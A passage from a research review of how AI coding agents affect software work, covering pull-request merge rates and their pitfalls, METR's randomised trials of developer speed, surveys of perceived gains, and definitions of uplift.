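The first two columns below cover 7,122 agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and 6,628 human ones from the same projects. Li and colleagues published the first column. The second is calculated from their figures for merged and rejected pull requests, leaving out those still open. The third comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* by Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), who analysed 7,156 closed pull requests from the larger AIDev subset and kept only those on which someone other than the creator had commented or left a review.

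| Author | Merged, % of all submitted | Merged, % of all decided | Merged, % of decided and discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8 | 82.7 | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Claude Code | 52.5 | 61.6 | 71.9 |
| Cursor | 51.4 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Devin | 48.9 | 50.3 | 61.6 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2 | 54.3 | 68.0 |

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) makes a larger comparison, between 31,268 closed agent pull requests and 6,135 human ones. Maintainers merged 76.8% of the agent pull requests and 82.8% of the human ones.

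Li and colleagues contrast their merge rates with SWE-bench Verified, on which the best systems then scored over 70%, and see a large gap between benchmark and practice. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks, while a merge rate covers whatever users chose to submit, often after several rounds of revision. The merge rate for human-written pull requests in these projects was 77%, which does not mean that people can solve only 77% of issues. The rates also describe products rather than models. Copilot's users, for example, can choose which model it runs, so a ranking of agents by merge rate cannot be compared directly with a ranking of models by benchmark score.

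Estimates of a single agent's merge rate vary widely, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its sample and denominator. Claude Code's rate is 52.5% in the table's first column, based on the 101 pull requests in Li and colleagues' data. Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 Claude Code pull requests and found that maintainers accepted 83.8%. *What 220,000 Pull Requests Reveal About Where Coding Agents Actually Excel* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a similar rate, 84.3%, from a study of 489 Python repositories.

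### Which pull requests count

In a hypothetical example, an agent submits 300 pull requests. Maintainers merge 90, close 70 without merging them and leave 140 open. The merge rate is 30% of submitted pull requests (90/300) but 56% of those decided (90/160). Both rates are correct, but a reader who sees only the second could think the agent is nearly twice as successful as a reader who sees only the first would.

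In *Speedrunning Open Source*, June Kim (2026) describes building an automated system that looked for open issues in hundreds of projects, wrote fixes and submitted them. Kim reports that 53 pull requests were merged and 63 were closed, so 46% of those decided were merged. Kim announced the post in May 2026 under the title *I submitted 316 AI-generated PRs to open source*. If both counts date from about the same time, 200 pull requests were still open and 17% of those submitted had been merged.

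Whether open pull requests are counted can also reverse a ranking. In the table, Devin's merge rate is well above Copilot's across all submissions but below it across decided pull requests, because about 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open, compared with fewer than 3% of Devin's. Excluding open pull requests overstates the success of an agent whose work maintainers ignore, while including them understates the success of an agent that submitted most of its work shortly before the data were collected.

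A closed pull request is not always a failure either. The blogger dparkmit points out in *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip* that GitHub has no reject button, so "closed" also covers changes that the author withdrew or that a project closed for procedural reasons. *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), by Stephen Toub of Microsoft, covers 878 Copilot pull requests to the core code of .NET, the company's software platform. By March 2026, maintainers had merged 535, 253 were closed and 90 were still open. The merge rate was 61% of all the pull requests, or 68% excluding the open ones. According to Microsoft's records, many of the closed ones were never reviewed. Toub had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the closures by cause, and it attributed 112 to drafts that expired after 30 days without activity and only 41 to a wrong approach by the agent.

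According to Popescu and colleagues, Copilot can open a draft pull request on its own, while Codex opens one only after a person has approved the work. A poor Codex attempt that the user discards therefore leaves no record on GitHub, while a poor Copilot attempt counts against Copilot. This probably explains part of Codex's lead. It would also explain why half of the merged Codex pull requests in their sample were merged within 30 seconds, too fast for anyone to have reviewed the code after submission.

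### How the mix of tasks changes the total

AIDev includes task-type labels that a language model assigned to the pull requests. Using these labels, Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 84.0% of routine chores, 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements. Reviewers may be less strict about documentation because mistakes in it can't break the software. Documentation is also the only task on which some agents had a higher acceptance rate than people. In Li and colleagues' data, maintainers accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of people's.

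Because acceptance varies widely by type of task, an agent's acceptance rate can rise on every type while its overall rate falls. In the example below, the starting rates are close to those Pinna and colleagues measured, but the task counts and later rates are invented.

| Period | Documentation | New features | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 656 of 800 (82%) | 132 of 200 (66%) | 788 of 1,000 (78.8%) |
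| Late | 170 of 200 (85%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 730 of 1,000 (73.0%) |

The agent gains three points on documentation and four on features, but its overall rate drops by almost six because its users now mostly ask for features. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Holding the mix of tasks constant corrects for it. With the early mix, the late agent's overall rate would have been 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 70% = 82%, a rise of about three points.

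### Why acceptance stayed flat

Pinna and colleagues found that Devin was the only agent whose acceptance rate had a consistent upward trend, of 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks. They describe a rise from about 60% to 80%, but the weekly rates were noisy, and a straight line explains only a third of their variation. Devin averaged 68% over the last 11 weeks, well below 80%. The other agents' rates showed no consistent trend, although benchmark scores were rising fast in 2025.

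One explanation, for which the study offers some support, is that people give better agents harder work. Between the early and late weeks, the share of pull requests that added new features grew by 9.8 percentage points for Devin, 8.1 for Copilot and 18.4 for Claude Code. Devin's rate therefore rose even though its mix of work became harder.

But the effect is too small to hide much progress. The acceptance rate is 16 percentage points higher for documentation than for features. Features' share of Copilot's pull requests rose by 8.1 points, so even if all of that increase replaced documentation, its overall acceptance rate would fall by only 0.081 × 16, or 1.3 points. The same calculation gives about three points for Claude Code. Codex's feature share fell by 5.7 points, and its acceptance rate stayed flat too. An agent would need a 25-point shift from documentation to features to cancel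 a four-point improvement on both kinds of task.

These categories are crude, and users may have moved to harder features and bugs within them. Size is one rough sign of difficulty. In Microsoft's records, the merge rate was 80% for changes of up to 10 lines and 64% for changes of 101 to 500 lines, a gap as wide as the one between documentation and features. Nobody has measured how much difficulty changed within each category in AIDev, so the explanation could still be right.

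A simpler explanation for the flat rates is that the study covered only one summer, which is too short to detect steady improvement. It had 12 weeks of data for Codex and 11 for Copilot. In METR's review, test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. At that pace, rates would rise four to six points over 11 weeks, and the average for the second half would be only two to three points above the average for the first. The standard error of that difference is about two points for an agent with about 2,000 pull requests, and nearly eight for Claude Code, which had 139.

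Over the ten months Toub covers, Microsoft merged 42% of Copilot's decided pull requests in May 2025, about 60% from August to October, and about 71% from January to March 2026. Toub attributes the rise mainly to better preparation. At first, Copilot could not download the packages it needed to build the code and had no build instructions. Toub puts the merge rate at 38% before the first fixes and 69% after them. But the second figure includes all the later months, when the models were also improving, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preparation.

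The choice of tasks changed there too, partly toward easier work, whereas the harder-work explanation assumes that tasks got harder. The team learned to avoid giving Copilot open-ended problems, which would raise the merge rate even if the agent had not improved. Newer models also let the team use Copilot for a broader range of work. The rise from 60% to 71% therefore reflects better models, better instructions and more careful choice of tasks, in unknown proportions.

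### Who merges the code and who edits it

A merge doesn't always mean that someone independent approved the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters merged their own pull requests in 77.5% of merged agent cases and 57.6% of merged human cases. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which collects statistics on agents' public activity, examined 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least 10 stars. No person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. For July and August, the share was 54.5%, from a sample of 268. An owner who merges an agent's work has still chosen to keep it, but this is a weaker test than approval by someone independent.

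Self-merging also inflates people's merge rates. *Merged, Not Measured* compared agents' and people's attempts to make software faster. In a paired set of fixes, maintainers merged 40% of the agents' and 79% of the people's, but much of the gap came from people who merged their own unapproved changes. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates in the study's main sample were 39% for agents and 35% for people, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents' work has also been found to be self-merged more often than people's. The findings probably differ because Codex and Claude Code usually submit under their user's account, so the user can merge the change, while Copilot and Devin submit under bot accounts and have to wait for someone else.

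Many merged changes are also joint work. In Microsoft's project, people added commits (saved sets of edits) to 52% of the Copilot pull requests they merged. Someone other than the author did so for 10% of human pull requests. The merge rate was 86% with such help and 55% without. Some of that difference may arise because maintainers prefer to repair promising changes.

By a stricter count of the same records, maintainers merged 158 of the 788 pull requests they decided on, or about 20%, without any further commits after the first human comment. That is close to the 23% of single attempts that METR's maintainers would have merged, although the projects, models and tasks all differ. The 68% headline rate describes an agent working with experienced engineers, rather than alone as in a benchmark.

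Unlabelled AI code further complicates the comparison. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined about 212,000 pull requests that change the files used to set up servers and networks. Within the same repository, the merge rate for labelled agent work was 8.4 percentage points lower than for human work, while the rate for unlabelled agent work was only 2.1 points lower. Across repositories, unlabelled agent work had a merge rate 1.6 points higher than human work, probably because more of it went to projects that also merge human work at high rates. The mix of projects can therefore reverse a comparison, as the mix of tasks can. Reviewers may be harsher on labelled work, but developers who omit the label may also check the code more carefully before they submit it.

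### Overloaded maintainers and bans

Agents can produce changes faster than people can review them. Toub opened nine pull requests from a phone during one flight in January 2026 and estimated that they created five to nine hours of work for reviewers. A week later, three were still open.

Some projects merge few of the pull requests they receive. Greptile's *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* found that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project, merged 9% of pull requests for new features and 35% of those for refactors, which reorganize existing code. In AIDev, Pinna and colleagues found merge rates of 66% for agents' new features and 71% for their refactors, though the two sources may treat open pull requests differently. People's merge rates also change over time. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found that newcomers'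 merge rates in popular projects declined on most types of task, with new features the main exception. An agent whose merge rate stayed the same in such projects would therefore have improved relative to newcomers.

Some projects no longer judge agents' code on its merits. Kim reports that the maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool, stopped accepting any outside pull requests. The curl project, which develops a data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after many AI submissions cut the share of reports that described real flaws from 15% to 5%. Kim's system submitted 13 changes to the machine-learning library tinygrad, whose maintainer merged one, closed the other 12 and banned the account. At another organization, one maintainer closed three of Kim's pull requests within 21 seconds.

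Kim attributes 13% of all the closures to AI policies or to maintainers who checked whether the author was a bot, and 39% to the system's own errors, such as fixing an outdated issue or ignoring a project's rules for contributors. Another 18% happened because someone else had already fixed the problem or a newer change had replaced the fix. By this count, prejudice against AI was a minor cause, but Kim classified the closures and had a stake in the result.

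Other projects allow AI under conditions. The web framework Litestar has a written AI policy, and so does a maintainer of Perl libraries who describes merging AI-drafted changes in *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026). That maintainer reviewed every change and fixed the resulting faults within days. Both bans and conditional policies distort merge rates. A ban lowers an agent's rate if people keep submitting to the project, and raises it if they take their weaker work elsewhere.

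### Reverts and rewrites after the merge

Maintainers do not seem to revert agents' merged code much more often than people's. If they were accepting it too easily, they should later have to revert or repair more of it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Maintainers reverted Codex's at about half the rate of people's and Devin's at about 1.3 times the rate of people's, while the rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from people's. In Microsoft's project, maintainers reverted 3 of 535 Copilot changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 other changes (0.8%), a difference well within chance.

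*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, and half of the fixes came in the first week. The odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. The agent that wrote the pull request also wrote the fix in about 70% of cases, so people didn't have to program most of the fixes, though someone still had to notice the faults.

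Whether agents' merged code is rewritten more than people's depends on the measure. Popescu and colleagues tracked 1,560 commits per agent, and as many by people, for up to three weeks after the merge. People's commits were more likely to survive with every line intact, but the differences were small. Claude Code's changes had especially high churn, meaning later commits altered a large share of the lines in the files it had touched. *Not All Agents Are Equal* instead divided later activity by the size of the original change, and Claude Code had the lowest churn of any group by that measure, people included. Its changes are large, with a median of 376 lines against about 60 for people in Popescu and colleagues' sample, so the same amount of later editing gives a lower churn figure when divided by the size of the change.

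## Randomised trials and surveys of developers using AI

A merge rate depends on which people use an agent and which tasks they give it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing which developers can use AI, or which tasks they can use it for. The difference between the groups is the uplift, measured in speed or output. Early trials found sizeable gains from simple coding assistants. In 2025, METR found that AI slowed down experienced programmers working on their own projects, although they believed it had sped them up. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

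### Early trials of coding assistants

The best-known early result comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues. Most of them worked at Microsoft or GitHub, which sell the tool they tested. In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested lines and whole functions as the user typed. A server counted as finished when it passed twelve tests, which participants could read but not change. Pay ranged from $160 for the fastest work down to $20. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, or 56% less time with Copilot (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

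Like a coding benchmark, this task was small, self-contained and graded by tests. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a basic web server probably resembles a lot of the code in the model's training data. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect in a trial inside a company, where engineers with AI did assigned coding work about 21% faster.

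Field experiments measure developers on their ordinary work instead of an assigned task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers. Those with access to a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained the most. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data.

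Counts of output can mislead because AI can raise them without any more work getting done. Becker and colleagues point out that developers with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one piece of work into several pull requests.

### METR's trial on developers' own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR tried to study real work using a measure that AI could not inflate. They recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and 23,000 GitHub stars. Each developer listed real issues to work on, split any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue.

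One developer of stdlib, a JavaScript library, listed a bug in a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

When the toss allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, put each change through the project's normal review and reported their total working time, including the time they spent on reviewers' comments. Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

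*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so that *S* = −50% means that AI halves the time and doubles the speed. Across 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, *S* was +19%, with a 95% interval of +2% to +39%. The tasks took longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

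Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were less accurate, with 34 economists forecasting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists forecasting 38%.

The evidence that AI slowed these 16 developers is modest, because the confidence interval for the slowdown starts just above zero. There is much stronger evidence that they misjudged the effect, since their estimate of a 20% time saving is about five standard errors from the measured result. Even if the true effect was zero, they greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

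### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, of which 84 hours were good enough to analyse. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time prompting and were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

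METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. The developers expected too much of AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was often unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The slowdown was larger on issues that the developers knew better. But the trial was too small to separate these causes reliably, and METR calls this part of its analysis speculative.

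Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the experienced users slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These results weaken the common objection that the developers were beginners with the tools, but they don't rule it out, because the groups were small and 50 hours may not be enough to learn when to rely on an agent. METR also notes that people who depend heavily on AI may have been less likely to sign up for the study, a problem that later grew much larger.

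The developers were also free to work without AI on any task. A developer who always knew when AI would save time, and used it only then, would not be slower on average. So if AI really slowed the developers down, they misjudged when to use it or had some other reason to use it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted being a little slower.

### How a good score fits with a slowdown

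The same models did reasonably well on benchmarks. On the 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks in METR's maintainer review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 54%, and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 32%. These scores are compatible with the slowdown because a benchmark measures how often an agent succeeds by itself, while the trial measured whether developers finished sooner with its help. That also depends on how fast the developers work alone and how much time they lose when an attempt fails.

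Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand. The developer first spends *c* minutes getting an attempt from the AI and checking it. With probability *p* the attempt is usable and needs *r* minutes of tidying, and otherwise the developer starts again by hand. The expected time is

*c* + *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *T*,

which is less than *T* only if *c* < *p*(*T* − *r*).

METR's earlier study of harder tasks can be used to estimate roughly when AI saves time, because its 18 tasks came from this trial. The tasks took people 78 minutes on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, and a passing patch needed about 26 minutes of further work. On these figures, AI saves time only if the developer spends less than 0.38 × (78 − 26), or about 20 minutes, on the attempt itself. If the developer spends 35 minutes on it, the task takes about 19% longer, which matches the trial.

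This calculation is too simple to take literally. Reviewing, cleaning up and waiting made up 13% of the developers' time, or about 12 minutes of a task that takes 93 minutes with AI. Prompting, debugging the AI's mistakes and idle time would have to account for the rest of the time spent on an attempt. Developers also keep parts of failed attempts. But the formula shows why a score has no fixed relation to time saved. At the same 38% success rate, a developer who is new to the project and needs four hours by hand can spend about 80 minutes on an attempt and still break even.

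Maintainers' standards further reduce *p*, because a patch that passes the tests may still be unfit to merge. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable or faster models to speed up even these developers. They also warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some small or new.

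For the returning developers, AI changed the time per task by −18% (95% interval −38% to +9%). For the new ones, the change was −4% (−15% to +9%). Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined change of about −6% (−16% to +5%). Taken at face value, the trial found a small speedup that could be due to chance.

The evidence for a difference between the trials is stronger than the evidence for the speedup itself. If the estimates are independent, the change from +19% (a slowdown) to −18% (a speedup) is a little over twice its standard error. However, it is not a clean measure of progress, because six of the original 16 developers did not return and those who did may have been unusual. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly states that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group essentially unchanged.

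The new developers gained less from AI than the returning ones, which is mildly surprising. METR had suggested after the first trial that AI might help more on small, new projects, and these were more common in the new group. The difference is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

METR does not trust the trial's overall result. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". The main reason is a selection effect. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

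### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

An invented example shows how large this bias could be. A developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI barely helps with six of them but cuts the other four to 20 minutes each.

| Kind of task | Number | Total time by hand | Total time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 360 min | 342 min |
| Well suited to AI | 4 | 240 min | 80 min |
| All | 10 | 600 min | 422 min |

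Across all the developer's tasks, AI saves 178 of 600 minutes, or 30%. If the developer submits only the six ordinary tasks, the trial can only measure the saving on those, which is 18 of 360 minutes, or 5%. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because it happens after the developer has removed the tasks on which AI makes the most difference.

However, not all developers withheld tasks. If four developers in ten withhold all their AI-friendly tasks and the other six submit everything, the submitted tasks would take 5,040 minutes by hand and 3,900 minutes with AI. The measured saving would be 23% instead of 30%, so withholding tasks lowers the measured saving by only about a quarter.

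The trial would miss most of a large speedup only if the developers who gain the most also stayed out of it. Some evidently did, though METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The trial's result is therefore probably a lower bound, but it cannot show how much higher the true figure is. Savings of 10% and 40% are both compatible with what METR observed, and they have very different implications for a firm or a forecaster.

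### Pay, parallel agents and unfinished work

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Lower pay makes people less willing to do tedious work by hand, so it probably increased the selection effect. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay. But pay and expectations both changed between the trials, so METR can't tell how much selection a higher rate would have prevented.

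Unfinished tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents have also made working time harder to define. A developer might give an agent a task, work on something else for 40 minutes and then spend ten minutes checking the result. Counting all 50 minutes would understate the benefit of AI, but counting only the ten spent checking might overstate it if the developer was also monitoring the agent during the other 40. This was less of a problem in the first trial because most people worked on one thing at a time.

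Some developers also told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or that the finished work differed in code quality, tests or documentation. Comparing times doesn't account for the quality of the finished work. These differences could bias the result in either direction.

### Alternative designs

METR listed six ways to continue its research, each of which has drawbacks:

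- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, should persuade more people to accept tasks without AI.
- Records of real AI use, such as commits and transcripts, cover far more work, but nobody has randomised who uses AI.
- Questionnaires are cheap but depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI.
- Experiments in which everyone does the same task prevent developers from withholding tasks, at the cost of realism.
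- Tests of agents working alone measure ability, and their link to human productivity is indirect.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from choosing tasks, but would deter even more developers and give less precise results.

METR has since tried the fixed-task design in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

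This design solves the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. The 1.8 figure is the gain from one model to a newer one, so it can't be compared with METR's earlier figures, which compare AI with no AI. A series of such comparisons could still track progress if nobody is willing to work without AI any more. However, the design returns to the 2022 kind of experiment, with one assigned task and a result that a program can measure. AI companies can easily train their models on work like improving a script's running time, so the gain on messier work may be smaller.

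### Other recent trials

Since mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that times professional developers on their own work with and without current agents. The closest recent evidence concerns other people or other outcomes.

Anthropic ran a randomised trial on how AI affects the learning of coding skills. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that the 52 software engineers had to learn a new Python library, and that those with AI finished only marginally faster. On a quiz about what they had just used, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The small time saving indicates that unfamiliarity alone does not guarantee a large gain from AI, although METR had suggested that AI might help most with unfamiliar code.

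In December 2026, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* reported a larger trial, in which 400 randomly chosen social scientists received Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short to see an effect, since papers take a long time. Starting more projects also does not necessarily mean finishing more, just as opening more pull requests does not necessarily mean delivering more software.

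The control group could use AI too, which makes the effect of using it hard to estimate. In the group with Claude Code, 42% of researchers used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of free access, which changed the habits of a minority of researchers. The effect on those who changed could be much larger than 14%. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt agents, and they produced more research than those who had not. That comparison is less informative because productive researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools.

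Studies without randomisation also find that activity rises more than finished work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI agents increased pull requests by 23% across 718 firms, with no significant rise in the firms' software output. Results are hard to combine because they depend so much on the choice of measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures in research on coding assistants and productivity, though a study typically uses only five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence does not yet support a simple answer for all settings.

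### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they measure what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. On average, respondents had 12 years of programming experience but had used coding agents for only seven months.

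The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR was more interested in the value of the work, since people may use AI to do quick but unimportant tasks. It asked respondents to estimate how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR was surprised that answers to the first and last questions differed noticeably, because it had designed the two questions to give roughly equivalent answers.

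Respondents estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with respondents believing the gains are large, but METR considers it weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from respondents' employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their entire wage.

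METR's survey sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. This selection effect could work in the opposite direction from the one in the trials, which lose people who refuse to give up AI. METR removed ten respondents who gave many inconsistent answers, but this check would not catch answers that were consistent but wrong.

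METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know better than most that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR leans slightly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may be less suited to their work.

METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It had doubts about two more. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was more an increase in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

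### Felt and measured speed

The following table converts all the results to speed factors. A speed factor of 2 means a task takes half as long. For the company experiments, the conversion assumes that people worked the same hours and the tasks stayed the same size.

| Evidence | Change in time per task | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot experiment, measured | −56% | 2.3 |
| Three company experiments, measured | −21% | 1.3 |
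| Early-2025 trial, measured | +19% | 0.84 |
| Early-2025 trial, felt | −20% | 1.25 |
| Follow-up, returning developers, measured | −18% | 1.2 |
| Follow-up, new developers, measured | −4% | 1.04 |
| Survey in early 2026, felt | −67% | 3 |

The survey's threefold speedup is far larger than any in METR's trials. Part of the gap may be real, because the survey came later and covered more kinds of work, and the follow-up trial lost some of the heaviest AI users. But at least part of it is probably due to respondents overestimating their speedup. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools, also cautions that what developers report may not match the work they deliver.

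Self-reports can't be corrected by a fixed amount because the direction of the error varies. In METR's first trial, developers' perceived speed was about 1.5 times their measured speed. Dividing the survey's answer by 1.5 would reduce it from 3 to 2. In the 2022 Copilot experiment, participants estimated a gain of 35%, below the 56% that Peng and colleagues measured. If they meant a 35% saving in time, the same method would raise the survey's answer from 3 to about 4.4.

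Both experiments suggest that people's estimates reflect their expectations more than their experience. METR's developers predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after many hours of slower work they still believed it had saved 20%. Peng and colleagues showed their control group a one-minute video and asked how much Copilot would have helped. The group's average answer was 35%, the same as that of the people who had just used it. The METR developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how much AI would change those times.

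Self-reports may still be useful for tracking change if their bias stays about the same. The survey's estimates of value rose by a factor of about 1.5 between March 2025 and March 2026. The measured speed factor for the returning developers in METR's trials rose from 0.84 to 1.2, also a factor of about 1.5. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the measures differ and the interval for the developers' improvement runs from about 1.05 to 2. Respondents also gave their 2025 figures a year later, when newer tools may have made the older tools seem worse than they had at the time. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would allow a comparison between their forecast for 2027 and the gain they report then.

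## Code output and time saved inside AI organisations

The companies that build AI agents, and some of the groups that study them, also use agents heavily. Their work leaves records even if nobody agrees to work without AI. But the records show only what people produced. Calculating the gain from AI requires estimating how long the same work would have taken by hand, and people with agents take on work they would never have done by hand. Estimates based on these records therefore tend to exaggerate the gain. Trials tend to understate it when developers withhold the tasks where AI would help most.

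### Three kinds of uplift

In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR defines three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do their pre-AI work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is the factor by which the value of their work has risen, allowing for the change in what they do. Under some simplifying assumptions,

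uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Suppose a programmer spends five hours a day on code and five on other work, such as planning and meetings, and produces one unit an hour of either. AI then makes coding four times faster but doesn't speed up the other work. If the programmer still spends five hours on each, daily code output rises from 5 units to 20, while output of other work stays at 5.

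With AI, the old day's 5 units of code take 1.25 hours and all of its work takes 6.25 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 10/6.25, or 1.6. Without AI, the new day's work would take 20 hours of coding and 5 of other work, so the uplift on new tasks is 25/10, or 2.5. The uplift in value depends on how much the extra code helps without more planning. If value is the square root of code times other work, it rises from √(5 × 5) = 5 to √(20 × 5) = 10, an uplift of 2, or 4^0.5.

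The ordering holds because the programmer could have chosen a different mix of work. With AI, ten hours are enough for 1.6 times the old day's work, or 8 units each of code and other work. The programmer chose 20 units of code and 5 of other work instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much, and value has risen by a factor of at least 1.6. Without AI, ten hours would have been enough for 40% of the new day's work, or 8 units of code and 2 of other work. The programmer used to choose 5 units of each instead, so 40% of the new value is at most the old value, and value has risen by a factor of at most 2.5. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the result for any number of tasks, provided that doubling every output doubles the value. Economists use the same argument to bound changes in the cost of living.

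The three figures move apart as AI gets faster. The table below repeats the calculation for other speeds.

| Speedup in coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
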